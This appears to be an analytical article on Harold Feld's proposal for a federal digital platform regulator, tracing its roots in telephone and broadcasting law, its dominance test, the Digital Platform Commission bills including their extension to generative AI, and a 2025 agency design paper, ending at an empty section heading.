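# Harold Feld's proposal for a federal digital platform regulator, and its extension to AI

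## Harold Feld and the communications law he argues from

Harold Feld is an American telecommunications lawyer and senior vice president of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group in Washington, DC. He proposes that Congress treat digital platforms, such as search engines, social networks and online marketplaces, as a distinct industry, with its own statute and a federal agency to supervise it. Feld (2019) sets out the idea most fully in *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*, where he models it on telephone and broadcasting regulation. He has since applied the same model to artificial intelligence.

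Feld worked in media and telecommunications law before he turned to platforms. After Princeton and Boston University's law school, he clerked for the D.C. Court of Appeals, according to his staff biography at Public Knowledge. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Harold Feld Bio* (2013) lists a post at the law firm Covington & Burling and almost ten years at Media Access Project, which argued for the public interest in media and telecommunications policy. Public Knowledge then hired him as legal director to lead its cases in the courts and before the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates telephone, radio and later communications services. He also writes a long-running blog, "Tales of the Sausage Factory", on the same subjects.

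Feld's proposal reflects his perspective as an advocate who has spent his career pressing the FCC to act. He writes that, in his two decades of practice, the FCC's lawyers usually asked what the federal appeals court in Washington would permit, and rarely what Congress had intended. In his experience, agencies hold back from using their powers more often than they overreach, so he wants Congress to define a regulator's powers broadly and in plain terms.

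### Lawsuits and standing rules

American antitrust law covers every industry. It prohibits monopolisation and anticompetitive mergers, and its enforcers mostly act by suing a particular company over something it has done or a merger it plans. A sector-specific regulator instead writes rules for one industry in advance, checks that firms obey them and amends them as the industry changes.

An episode Feld recounts shows the difference. In the 1970s the FCC decided that a daily newspaper should not own a broadcast station in its own city, and it ordered papers in about 20 markets to give up their stations, although none had broken antitrust law. The Supreme Court upheld the order as a reasonable way to encourage diverse sources of news, whereas an antitrust court would have needed to find a violation first.

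The strictest duties in communications law fall on common carriers, businesses that must serve everyone on just and reasonable terms. The idea is older than any antitrust statute, and judges once applied it to inns and toll roads. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1876), the Supreme Court let Illinois impose similar duties on grain elevators, although they were a new technology built entirely with private money. Feld uses the case to show that novelty does not exempt an industry. He also argues that common carriage has never depended on monopoly. *Munn* supports that claim less well, because the Court noted that the nine elevator firms agreed on prices and formed a "virtual monopoly". His taxi example is stronger. Cabs compete, yet regulators treat them as common carriers because a passenger already inside one has little ability to negotiate the fare.

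Congress has usually given such rules to an independent commission, a multi-member agency that it meant to shield from direct presidential control. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law across most of the economy, typically has three members from the president's party and two from the other, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. Under a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, the president could remove its commissioners only for misconduct or neglect of duty. The Supreme Court overruled that precedent on June 29, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A commission can still have several members and seats for both parties, but Congress can no longer protect FTC commissioners from dismissal at will. Before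 the ruling, Public Knowledge's *Why the Minority Party Matters for Independent Agencies* argued that minority commissioners influence an agency's work even when the majority outvotes them. That influence is much weaker if the president can dismiss them.

### Enthusiasm, concentration and law

Feld sees the same pattern in each new communications network. People greet it with euphoria, a few companies come to control it, the public turns against them, and Congress eventually legislates. His first case is the telegraph, which Walt Whitman celebrated in verse as part of a divine plan to join the nations. A few years later, by Feld's account, the owners of Western Union used their control of the wires to secure the disputed presidential election of 1876 for Rutherford B. Hayes. That overstates the company's power, since a commission set up by Congress awarded Hayes the contested votes. But the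 underlying worry was justified, because whoever ran the wires could delay a message, read it or refuse it. By the beginning of the 20th century, the law treated the telegraph as a common carrier.

Long distance was the bottleneck in the telephone industry. The American Telephone & Telegraph Company (AT&T) controlled the national long-distance lines and used them to crush independent local companies, whose customers could not call out of town. AT&T responded to a Justice Department antitrust challenge with the Kingsbury Commitment, a promise to connect the independents to its lines.

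Congress first regulated the telephone as a common carrier in the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910, not in 1914 as Feld's book says. The act put interstate telephone companies under the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator. AT&T made the Kingsbury Commitment in December 1913, which the book dates to 1911. These corrections matter for Feld's argument because a regulator had already held authority over telephones for three years when antitrust enforcers obtained AT&T's concession.

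Congress took longer to settle how to regulate radio. A 1912 law introduced federal licences. In 1927 Congress created the Federal Radio Commission to distribute them in a way that prevented interference between stations and served "the public interest, convenience and necessity". The Communications Act of 1934 then brought wire and radio together under the new FCC. Feld concludes from the 22 years between the first radio law and the final structure that Congress should expect to deliberate at length over platforms too.

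He also finds stable aims in the 1934 act: service for all Americans, consumer protection, public safety and competition. Broadcasting added a concern for democracy, because a station could shape the opinions of a whole city, so the two branches of the law developed differently. Telephone regulators dealt extensively with prices and left the content of calls alone, while broadcasting regulators focused on local news and diverse viewpoints and rarely considered prices. Feld thinks platforms need rules from both branches, because people use them to talk to each other and to receive news and entertainment.

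Feld writes most angrily about the last period in this history. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local telephone monopolies to lease parts of their networks to competitors at regulated wholesale prices, and it lifted many limits on companies entering each other's markets. Voice customers benefited from intense competition. But from 2001 the FCC, under its chairman Michael Powell, treated deregulation as a way to create competition rather than a reward for it. It removed the leasing requirements, and the incumbents drove out their rivals. Southwestern Bell and Verizon eventually bought the two largest national competitors, AT&T and WorldCom. Feld writes that consumers in most markets were left with a choice of two wireline providers. He contrasts this with Europe, where regulators made network leasing work better.

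### Tools from the telephone network

Feld summarises his method in *From the Telegraph to Twitter*, an article that followed the book. He argues that governments should look at how they regulated earlier disruptive communications technologies and adapt what worked, instead of creating regulatory models from scratch. Most of what he would adapt began as a solution to a specific problem on the telephone network.

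Interconnection is the duty of one network to exchange traffic with another. Feld explains why a market may not provide it on its own. Networks of similar size connect for free because each needs to reach the other's customers. Once one grows larger, a broken connection hurts the smaller network more, so the larger one can charge for access or refuse it. Customers then have another reason to join the larger network, and the gap widens. The 1996 act addressed this by requiring all telecommunications carriers to interconnect. In a related rule for equipment, the FCC's 1968 *Carterfone* decision let customers attach devices that AT&T had not supplied, though the standard telephone jack took years of further rulemaking. Feld's substitute for platforms is the open application programming interface, a published connection point that lets one company's software work with another's.

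Number portability lets customers keep their telephone number when they change company, so people who have that number can still reach them. To allow this, the industry had to restructure how it administered numbers and routed calls, and carriers at first had ten days to complete a transfer. The new system also made it possible for callers to display a false number, which is called spoofing. A rule that matters a good deal to Feld bars the carrier losing the customer from using the transfer request as an occasion to talk that customer out of leaving. He wants similar rules for moving personal data between platforms, but he admits that the comparison is somewhat misleading. Unlike a telephone number, the data also stays with the old platform, and a list of contacts contains information about people who never asked to move. He therefore adds a right for departing users to have the old platform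 delete their data, and a right for third parties to delete what the new platform has received about them.

A non-discrimination rule requires a carrier to offer similar customers similar terms. A florist or a burglar-alarm company could get a toll-free number on the same terms as any other business, including the telephone company's own businesses. The rule forbids only unreasonable distinctions, so a telephone company may still refuse to connect a device that would damage the network.

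How well a non-discrimination rule works depends heavily on its drafting, and Feld illustrates this with two provisions of a 1992 cable television law. The first stopped cable operators from withholding their own channels from rival distributors such as satellite companies. Regulators could check complaints against the contracts that the same channels had signed with cable operators elsewhere. Satellite companies got enough programming to become serious competitors, even though the FCC took more than 15 years to close a loophole for channels delivered by land line. The second provision was supposed to protect independent channels from cable operators that favoured their own. It did not require operators to carry any channel, so they could always find a pretext for refusal, and Feld considers it practically useless.

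Limits on the use of data are the least familiar of these tools. The FCC developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, and Congress wrote them into the 1996 act as protection for "customer proprietary network information", or CPNI. Feld uses burglar alarms as an example. A company that wants to sell alarms that work over the telephone line must tell the telephone company which customer it is connecting and how its equipment works. Without a rule, the telephone company could count the alarm customers to see whether the business was worth entering, copy the technology, and call the customer with its own offer before the rival had installed anything. The CPNI rules let a carrier use such information to provide the connection but not to compete. They also require the carrier to give a customer's information to a competitor when the customer asks. Feld describes the principle as regulating the use of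 information, not its collection. He would apply it to a marketplace such as Amazon, which sees the sales of every merchant on its site and also sells its own products.

### How well the telephone fits

Feld warns against applying the lessons of communications law "in cookie-cutter fashion". One reason in the book is that a telephone company sells a commodity, carrying the caller's words unaltered to the place the caller chooses, while a search engine is useful because it ranks some results above others. Feld therefore considers full common carriage largely unsuitable for platforms and asks for narrower rules, such as a ban on favouring affiliated services.

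Enforcing the telephone rules against platforms would be harder. When the FCC let telephone companies offer data services through separate affiliates, it could tell whether they were favouring those affiliates, because it already regulated the parent companies' prices and could inspect their books. State commissions watched them as well. Feld thinks it "entirely impractical" to set prices for platforms in this way, and he accepts that many of the old safeguards will probably be unavailable. He suggests filed contracts, audits and deadlines for resolving complaints as substitutes, and expects the oversight to be "massive and time-consuming".

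His account of the telephone system's quality is more open to dispute. Feld claims that joint federal and state regulation gave the United States a network that was "the envy of the world" until 21st-century deregulation weakened it. He points to worse telephone access in some rural areas, calls that fail to reach rural numbers, and outages of the 911 emergency line. These failures are serious, but they don't show how American service compares with service abroad. In the book, he also attributes the lost calls and 911 outages to the introduction of competition along the chain of companies that handle a call, though he otherwise wants more competition.

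The FCC's present leadership blames regulation instead. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, argued that outdated rules had forced companies to keep customers on "broken, antiquated networks" of copper wire, and cited one provider's report that it spent about $6 billion a year maintaining them. Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, also described the copper network as ageing, costly and vulnerable to theft and natural disaster. The provider has an interest in reporting a high figure, and the cost of maintaining old wire in 2026 is weak evidence of how good the service was in 1990. Still, ageing technology would explain part of the decline that Feld attributes to policy.

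A rival reading of the whole period is that regulators spent decades protecting the telephone monopoly, and there is solid evidence for it. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone company mergers from antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved them. In 1955 the FCC sided with AT&T against the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped on to the handset to keep a conversation private, and a federal court reversed the decision a year later. Feld concedes some of this, writing that the FCC long regulated the telephone as a "natural monopoly", a market thought to work best with a single supplier, and began opening the network only after antitrust suits in the 1950s and 1960s. He replies that Congress always regarded monopoly as second best, and that legislators in 1934 hoped radio telephony would bring AT&T some competition.

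Neither version covers all the facts. The FCC defended AT&T's handset in 1955, but 13 years later it opened the network to outside equipment, and it went on to write the first CPNI rules, although it took an antitrust suit to break AT&T up. Feld relies heavily on a statute's opening statement of purpose, which he expects to guide the regulator and the courts, but the FCC worked under a single statement of purpose both when it protected the monopoly and when it began to dismantle it. His better safeguard is a private right of action, which would let competitors and users sue when the agency is captured or unwilling to act.

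## The 2019 book: which platforms to regulate, and why antitrust is not enough

Before Congress could adapt telephone rules for platforms, it would have to define which businesses are platforms and decide which of them are powerful enough to need the stricter rules. Feld worked out his answers in a series of blog posts in 2018. He explained in the first why regulating platforms was necessary and hard, proposed a definition in the second, and offered a test of dominance in the third. In its simplest form, as relayed in the Benton Institute's *Cost of Exclusion as a Proxy for Dominance in Digital Platform Regulation*, the test treats a company as dominant if it is "too big to lose access to". Public Knowledge and the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, published the resulting book in May 2019.

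### What counts as a platform

The book defines a digital platform by three conditions. People reach it over the internet. It connects two or more groups of users, and at least one group is open to the public, who can post, sell or interact as well as consume. It has strong network effects, so it becomes more valuable to each user as others join.

Feld sorts network effects by how fast value grows with the number of users, n. A broadcaster's value grows in proportion to its audience, n. If any user can contact any other, as on the telephone, value grows with the number of possible pairs, roughly n². If users can also form groups of any size, it grows with 2ⁿ. Going from 10 users to 20 doubles the first figure, quadruples the second and multiplies the third by about a thousand. A service whose value grows only as a broadcaster's does not qualify. The formulas are idealised because they assume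 that every possible connection is worth the same, when most people use only a few.

YouTube meets the definition because anyone can upload videos as well as watch them, and even the most popular channel accounts for such a tiny fraction of views that no single creator can bargain with the company. Netflix does not, because it makes or licenses the programmes it streams, and its subscribers supply none. Feld regards it as an online version of the television channel HBO.

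If a company also runs other businesses, the proposed law would cover only its platform activities. It would not apply to Walmart's shops even if Walmart's website became a marketplace like Amazon's, just as pharmacy rules apply only to the pharmacy counter inside a Walmart. The law would also exclude internet providers and operating systems. It would cover small platforms because they can do serious harm. After the 2019 mosque shooting in New Zealand, for example, copies of the gunman's video kept reappearing on the largest platforms because smaller ones still carried it.

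Feld treats Google Search as a platform throughout, but it is a harder case than he acknowledges. People searching the web don't connect with each other as callers or YouTube users do, so Search fits his definition only if publishing a web page counts as taking part in the search engine.

On his blog, Feld first defined a platform as an online service with two or more sides, at least one of them aimed at a mass market. The book added the requirement that the service have network effects. In 2020 Feld put the definition into statutory language, and in a post on Wetmachine, the site that hosts his blog, titled *An Ounce of Preventive Regulation is Worth a Pound of Antitrust*, he encouraged others to reuse it.

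### Measuring dominance by the cost of exclusion

Most of the book's competition rules would apply only to dominant platforms. Antitrust enforcers usually look for dominance by defining a market, meaning a group of products that customers treat as close substitutes, and then measuring a company's share of it. They set the market's boundaries by asking whether a company that was the only seller of those products could profitably impose a small but lasting price increase, which is hard to apply to services that users get for free.

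Platforms also bundle many services. At a Senate hearing in 2018, Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook overlapped with many companies, and Senator Lindsey Graham replied that none of them offered the same combination. Feld thinks each had a point. He rejects the idea of a single market for attention, because someone who watches the streaming site Twitch tonight has not left YouTube, which still has that person's data and can show them ads tomorrow. Courts have also struggled to define the market. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the FTC's monopoly case against Meta, Facebook's owner, after finding that TikTok competed in the same market.

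The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, in *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* (2021), makes a similar criticism of market definition, which can only count a product as inside or outside a market. Treating digital advertising as its own market implies that television advertising doesn't compete with it at all, while treating all advertising as one market implies that buyers see no difference between the two. Hovenkamp prefers to measure directly how sales respond to price changes, which is easier on platforms because they record nearly every transaction. This method works better for merchants and advertisers who pay platforms than for users who don't.

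Feld asks instead how much a person or business would lose without access. He takes his formula from a 2011 article by Rahul Tongia and Ernest Wilson:

cost of exclusion = V ÷ (N − n)

V is the total value of the network, including products that depend on it, as fax machines depended on the telephone. N is the "applicable population", everyone who might plausibly use the service, and n is the number who already do. The formula divides the network's value by the number of potential users who are not yet on it.

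Suppose the applicable population is 100 and value equals n², where n is the number of members. With 20 members, each outsider loses 400 ÷ 80, or 5. With 50 members the loss is 50, and with 80 it is 320. Value per member rises much more slowly, from 20 to 50 to 80. The two figures are equal when half the population has joined, and after that an outsider's loss exceeds a member's gain.

Feld argues that a platform should be presumed dominant once it reaches this halfway point, 50 per cent of its applicable population. Below that level, the agency would decide case by case. He describes a "phase shift" at 50 per cent, after which the cost rises exponentially. In the formula, however, the cost rises smoothly both below and above 50 per cent. Half is a defensible convention, but the formula does not show that a platform's power changes abruptly there.

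The formula also gives only an average for outsiders, whereas a business already on the platform has a more specific loss. In an invented example, a pottery shop sells $200,000 of goods a year through an online marketplace at a 20 per cent profit margin, earning $40,000. The marketplace then removes it. The shop recovers $60,000 of sales through its own website and a smaller rival marketplace, which yields $12,000 at the same margin, but spends $7,000 on advertising to get them. Its profit falls to $5,000, so its cost of exclusion is $35,000 a year.

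That figure also measures the marketplace's bargaining power. The marketplace could raise the shop's fees by almost $35,000 a year, and the shop would still do better to stay. If the shop could recover $180,000 of its sales at no extra expense, exclusion would cost it only $4,000, and a large fee increase would drive it away. Feld makes the same connection when he writes that a platform has market power if it can worsen its terms without losing many users.

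Exclusion from a platform can also cause non-commercial harm. People whom President Trump blocked on Twitter could no longer reply directly to his posts, and a federal court recognised that they had lost a way to take part in political debate. Someone outside a network may also miss an emergency alert. Feld therefore thinks that a platform offering unusual access to officials or reporters could be dominant for some purposes even if a fairly small share of the population uses it.

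Feld sets no monetary threshold. He doesn't say whether $35,000 is a high cost for a shop of that size, how many shops would have to face it, or how to weigh a merchant's lost profit against a citizen's lost access. A platform below the 50 per cent line therefore could not tell in advance whether the stricter rules applied to it. This is awkward for Feld, who concluded from the failures of the 1996 Telecommunications Act that rules should be as clear-cut and self-executing as possible.

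Even the 50 per cent line depends on a judgement about who belongs in the applicable population. Feld would narrow that population by language, region, internet speed and the nature of the service. An auction site might reach few internet users but most of the people who want to trade at auction. Deciding who those people are raises many of the questions he hoped to avoid by not defining a market.

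A high cost of exclusion makes a platform eligible for stricter rules but does not determine which ones. The agency could require the platform to let rivals connect to it, stop it favouring its own products, or restrict its acquisitions. The pottery shop would benefit most from what Feld calls due process rights. A marketplace that works like a shopping mall would owe its merchants reasonable notice of major changes, an explanation if it excluded them, and a chance to appeal. It could still remove a shop for a good reason, as an electricity company can cut off a customer who does not pay.

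### What a regulator adds to antitrust

Feld wants antitrust enforcement to continue, but he thinks it starts too late and covers too little. American courts do not read the law as making monopoly itself illegal, so the government has to prove both that a company holds monopoly power and that it gained or protected that power by illegitimate means. It must prove both again in each new case, even if it has already won against the same company. A regulator could find a platform dominant no matter how it became dominant, and the finding would stand until the company proved that the market had changed.

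Permanent oversight also helps with problems that no legislator foresaw. Telephone calls to parts of rural America began failing around 2010, but Congress did not pass a law addressing the problem until 2018. The FCC could act in the meantime because it already had a general power over unreasonable practices.

Competition would not fix some of the harms that worry Feld. Rival social networks could all design their services to be addictive or, as Facebook has admitted doing, secretly experiment on users' moods, without breaking antitrust law. He points out that Congress created the agencies for food, medicines and securities to protect people from dangerous products and financial abuses, not because those industries lacked competitors.

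Feld calls his recommendations on speech tentative. He thinks Congress should decide which content rules platforms must follow, rather than press companies to adopt "voluntary" codes, which lets politicians avoid hard choices and opens the way to what he calls "soft censorship". His model combines direct bans on conduct such as harassment with reporting duties and private moderation under government oversight. The First Amendment limits this model, because much hateful or false speech is legal. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to show in a feed as protected expression, which weakens Feld's view that platforms have only a slight constitutional interest in those choices.

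All this depends on an agency that uses its powers. Feld recalls an employer who put out plastic owls to frighten pigeons from a courtyard. The owls worked until the pigeons noticed that nothing happened when they came closer and began perching on them. The FCC has sometimes been similarly ineffective. In 2001, a court referred a complaint about the price of prison telephone calls to the agency, which issued its first interim limits in 2013.

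Creating a regulator can also limit antitrust enforcement. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust claim over a telephone company's treatment of rivals, partly because a regulator already supervised that conduct. It did so even though the 1996 act contained a clause preserving antitrust law. Feld wants Congress to specify whether each regulatory tool displaces antitrust law. Without such language, a new agency might leave platforms less exposed to antitrust suits than they are now.

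### From data portability to breakup

The book's mildest tools are data portability, open programming interfaces and limits on the use of merchants' data, all adapted from the telephone network. Portability would apply to every platform, while only dominant ones could be required to open their interfaces. The agency could also order companies to license essential patents and copyrights on reasonable terms.

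A ban on favouring affiliated services is harder to enforce, because users can rarely detect bias in a platform's rankings. Feld proposes "black-box testing", in which the agency or a neutral party checks an algorithm for bias without disclosing its code. A business that complained would need reasonable initial evidence of harmful discrimination, but would not have to prove intent. The platform would then have to show either that it had not discriminated or that it had a permitted reason for doing so.

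Stronger measures would restrict the platforms' growth. Feld wants a presumption against dominant platforms buying companies in neighbouring markets, because those companies are the most likely to become rivals. The platforms could still build competing services themselves. He also suggests that Congress could bar any company from controlling more than 30 per cent of digital advertising, though he concedes that both the market and "control" would be hard to define.

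If a platform remained too powerful, the agency would normally begin by requiring it to offer tied products separately, which is called unbundling. It could then require the platform to run a line of business through a separate affiliate with its own board, accounts and equipment. Breakup would come last, partly because courts are reluctant to order it and the Constitution prevents Congress from passing a law to break up a named company. But Feld's main objection to breakup, which he calls the "starfish problem", is economic.

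Feld argues that breaking up a dominant platform may not end its dominance, much as some starfish can regrow from their pieces. If the government separated Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, Facebook would still have about two billion users, while Instagram would dominate photo-sharing and WhatsApp would dominate messaging. One might eventually overwhelm the others, or all three might avoid competing with each other. Separating Google from YouTube would reduce the data available to each, but Google would still lead in search and YouTube in online video.

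Feld's argument about acquisitions, however, suggests that a breakup could create competition. If companies in neighbouring markets are the most likely challengers to a dominant platform, an independent Instagram would be well placed to challenge Facebook. Feld accepts that the separated companies might compete, but thinks this unlikely without further regulation.

The breakup of AT&T is the best available test of whether antitrust is enough. The Justice Department sued the company in 1974, and a settlement in 1982 divided its local networks among seven regional companies. AT&T kept its long-distance business, and the settlement barred the regional companies from offering long-distance service. The FCC kept regulating AT&T as a dominant long-distance carrier until 1995, when the company still had nearly 60 per cent of the market. After the 1996 Telecommunications Act gave the regional companies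 a way into long distance, they bought one another and then the main long-distance carriers. By the end of 2006, three companies owned the local networks of the original seven.

This supports Feld's view that a breakup needs continuing rules to last, but it is weaker evidence for the starfish comparison. The pieces merged with the permission of antitrust enforcers and the FCC, rather than growing back through network effects alone. The merged companies also faced cable and wireless competitors, so the old national monopoly did not return.

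The case also shows why Feld wants both antitrust enforcement and regulation. Breaking up AT&T took an antitrust suit, but the FCC had already made the company separate some of its businesses, and the breakup followed many of the same lines. He therefore thinks that requiring separate affiliates could make a breakup unnecessary or, if it doesn't, help determine how to divide the company.

### Antitrust remedies fitted to each platform

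Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, called the book "a tour de force" in its foreword. His praise is weak evidence of how the wider field received the book, because the foreword was invited and he already supported new rules for digital companies.

Hovenkamp makes the most substantial case against a general platform law. Regulation suits air travel, electricity and telecommunications because the companies in each industry use similar technology and have similar relationships with their customers. Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google have different inputs, products and business partners, and in his view share little beyond their size and heavy use of digital technology. Broad rules could therefore reduce quality or innovation in one business while addressing a problem that exists only in another.

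Hovenkamp also disputes the idea that platform markets inevitably end with one winner. He argues that large platforms have to compete on merit or use exclusionary practices to stay dominant, and that a court can prohibit those practices one company at a time. He opposes most breakups because they would destroy economies of scale that benefit consumers and suppliers. He would prefer courts to change how a platform makes decisions internally, or to require it to work with rivals' services and pool valuable data. He accepts regulation for some matters, especially privacy, and thinks mergers may need new law.

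The book appeared two years before that article but already addresses the argument that platforms are too varied to form one industry. Feld argues that they share an economic structure even when they sell different things. Their users play several roles, they can expand cheaply into new services, and they see almost everything that happens on their systems while merchants and customers see very little. He also expects the agency to choose from the toolkit to suit each platform, and concedes that a single ownership limit is unlikely to make sense for all of them.

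That reply partly answers the objection. Retailers and video sites can reasonably follow the same rules on notice, appeals and the use of merchants' data. They have less in common in ranking or acquisitions, where Feld's agency would have to study each company much as an antitrust court does.

But Hovenkamp's approach relies on judges to use powers they have often been reluctant to use. He himself describes a bias against antitrust enforcement since the late 20th century. He also criticises *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), in which the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to define a market when challenging agreements between a company and its suppliers or customers, even if they had direct proof of market power. Many cases against platforms concern such agreements.

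Someone also has to supervise a remedy designed for one company. A federal judge oversaw the AT&T settlement until Congress replaced it in 1996. In September 2025 the judge in the government's search monopoly case against Google declined to make the company sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The judge also set up a technical committee to help enforce the order. The remedy resembles those that Hovenkamp favours, and it came almost five years after the government filed suit. Feld's agency could have imposed similar duties sooner and without proving a violation. It could also impose them on a company that had done nothing wrong, using a test of dominance that has no fixed threshold for platforms below the 50 per cent line.

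## From book to bill: designing the agency, 2019 to 2026

Feld took the book's argument to Congress six months after publishing it. On November 14, 2019, the House Small Business Committee held a hearing on how large technology companies affect small firms. In *Testimony of Harold Feld*, Feld (2019) told the committee that a dominant platform can unintentionally do serious damage to a merchant. He compared such companies to a bull in a china shop, because a routine change to a search formula or a payment policy can cost thousands of businesses money at once.

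One of Feld's examples was Lindsay Ellis, who made video essays for YouTube and employed four people. Ellis used a five-second clip from *Dumbo* in a video about Disney's history of racism. YouTube's copyright system matched the song in the clip to Universal Music Group and let Universal place advertisements in the video, although Ellis's contract with a sponsor prohibited them. YouTube told Ellis that it had no appeal process and that she would have to go to court. If Universal had demanded the video's removal instead, copyright law would have let her file a counter-notice. Feld wanted Congress to make platforms treat small businesses fairly, but he did not want YouTube to abandon the system, and he admitted he had no clear solution.

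Most of Feld's proposals came from the book, and he said Congress could adopt them separately or together. He also wanted to ban punitive "most favoured nation" clauses, which require sellers to give a platform terms at least as good as they give its rivals. Sellers had accused Amazon of penalising them when their goods cost less on Walmart's site. A new marketplace gains little by charging lower fees under such a clause, because its sellers cannot pass the savings on to shoppers. Feld also proposed letting users install software directly from the web, without going through an app store. He suggested a "wobbly algorithm" that would sometimes recommend items slightly below the best match, to widen what people see.

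Feld used an example from Apple to argue for a single regulator. Apple's iOS 13 limited how other companies' apps could collect location data in the background. The change improved privacy and could save battery life, but Apple's own system kept collecting location data for its maps under a separate setting. Feld thought that an agency responsible for only privacy or only competition would handle the case badly. An agency responsible for both could make Apple follow the rules it set for other companies, or share data that did not identify anyone. The example is a good argument for considering privacy and competition together, but it fits poorly with the book, which excluded operating systems from the proposed law.

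Feld also cited three expert reports from that year, including a British one that recommended a digital regulator. Tom Lenard called the British plan "a risky experiment in public utility-style regulation", according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Panel Chaired by Obama Era Economics Advisor Not the Rx*. Lenard was not writing about Feld, but his objection partly applies to Feld's proposal. Feld again warned against copying telephone rules mechanically, but separate affiliates and unbundling are utility tools that need continuing supervision.

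### Codes written with the companies

Wheeler, who had written the book's foreword, soon proposed a less traditional agency. *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.* (Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman, 2020) called it the Digital Platform Agency. Gene Kimmelman had previously led Public Knowledge, so the plan came from people close to Feld and is not fully independent support for his idea.

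The agency's authority would rest on two old common-law duties. A duty of care would require companies to look for and reduce harm that their services might cause. A duty to deal would require companies that control an essential service to offer access without discrimination, as a ferry operator once had to carry every traveller. The agency would focus on companies with significant market power. It would have three commissioners serving staggered five-year terms, with no more than two from one party.

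The new element was a Code Council of industry and public representatives. The council would draft a code of conduct for a particular activity, either on its own initiative or after a request from the agency or a petition from the public. The code would be enforceable if the agency approved it. If the council produced nothing acceptable, the agency could act alone. Wheeler and colleagues pointed to fire and building codes, which industries help write and governments enforce. They also cited the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

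Feld distrusts "voluntary" codes that politicians press companies to adopt, but these codes would be legally binding and go through a public process. The two plans differ more over who writes the first draft of the rules. Feld would have Congress set many of the duties and the agency fill in the details. Wheeler and colleagues thought detailed rules would quickly become outdated, so they wanted Congress to set broad expectations and people who understood the technology to turn them into codes. That would bring in expertise the government lacks, but also give the companies early influence over their own obligations.

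### The Digital Platform Commission Act

Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado and Representative Peter Welch of Vermont, both Democrats, introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act in May 2022. Public Knowledge said the bill drew on Feld's concepts. Feld endorsed the bill and argued that an independent commission would resist manipulation by a president.

The bill proposed an agency structured like the FCC, with five commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. They could write rules, hold hearings, investigate companies, impose civil penalties and support research. The bill also included a Code Council, similar to the one in the 2020 plan, to recommend technical standards and codes of conduct.

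The commission could designate the largest companies as "systemically important digital platforms", which would face additional rules and merger review. It would base the designation on factors including a platform's market power, its number of daily users, its influence on the spread of news and how heavily small businesses depended on it. It would also consider whether exclusion from the platform could cause a person serious and immediate economic, social or political harm. This factor is close to Feld's cost of exclusion, but the bill did not adopt his formula or his 50 per cent presumption. The commissioners would have to weigh the factors themselves, so a company near the threshold would be as unsure of its status as under the book's test.

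When Bennet and Welch, by then also a senator, revised the bill in May 2023, they extended it to generative AI. The new definition of a digital platform included services offering content produced mainly by algorithmic processes. They also expanded the definition of such processes to cover the use of personal data to generate content or make decisions. The bill would require systemically important platforms to undergo audits of their algorithms and publish assessments of the risks they posed. The wider definition of a platform was necessary because Feld's definition requires a platform to connect its users to each other, which a chatbot does not have to do.

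Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced a separate bill in July 2023 to create a Digital Consumer Protection Commission. The commission would also have covered competition, privacy and national security, and would have required the dominant platforms to hold a federal licence. Graham's sponsorship showed that the idea of a new agency had some Republican support.

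Neither bill advanced. *Annotated Bibliography* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) lists every version of both bills up to March 31, 2026, with none from the Congress that began in January 2025. It does list a 2026 version of another bill, which would create a privacy agency.

### The 2025 design paper

With the bills stalled, Public Knowledge reconsidered what kind of agency Congress should create. In July 2024 it held a workshop for 25 specialists in law, technology and policy, including the Georgetown law professor Julie Cohen, Emma Llansó of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, and Wheeler. Feld and Lisa Macpherson, Public Knowledge's policy director, published their conclusions in April 2025 in *Building the Digital Platform Commission*.

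The participants considered three models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator* (2025). An independent commission tends to follow its procedures closely, especially when members of the minority party are present. An executive agency, which answers to the president, might carry out policy faster but could struggle to share authority with other agencies. Some participants preferred a research body that would set standards and promote transparency without formal enforcement powers. They compared it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights.

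Feld and Macpherson chose the commission, though they were unsure how Congress should structure it and whether a bill to create it could pass. The research body might have been easier to get through Congress, but a dominant company could ignore its findings. Most participants agreed that the agency needed powers to make rules, enforce them and conduct research, possibly on the model of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority.

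The proposed commission would have broad powers over competition and consumer protection. Public Knowledge lists its tasks as coordinating with existing agencies, setting standards, imposing remedies, monitoring compliance and suing companies directly. As Lenhart and Ramzanali note, the paper particularly emphasizes information. The commission would do its own research and make data available to researchers in universities and civil society. It would also have authority over platforms and AI tools.

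The participants disagreed about privacy, which some would have left to the FTC. Leaving it there would weaken Feld's argument from the Apple example, where privacy and competition were part of the same decision. A year earlier, Public Knowledge's *Digital Regulator Proposal* had suggested a compromise in which the new agency would protect privacy on platforms and a general federal law would protect it elsewhere.

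Feld and Macpherson wrote that a new agency with its own statute, "difficult as it is", would be better than extending an old law or enlarging an existing agency. Public Knowledge had already argued against giving the job to the FTC or the FCC. It said that the FTC lacked the experience to regulate platforms in advance, and that the FCC might favour the telephone and cable networks it already regulated. It added that having the FCC regulate platforms too would blur the line between regulating networks and regulating content. Public Knowledge also expected a new agency to cost less than training an old one, but gave no figures.

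When the paper came out, Feld added the practical reason that existing protections were scattered among agencies, each covering a small part of the problem, and that the federal government had already spent five years suing Google and Meta.

### Industry influence and overlapping authority

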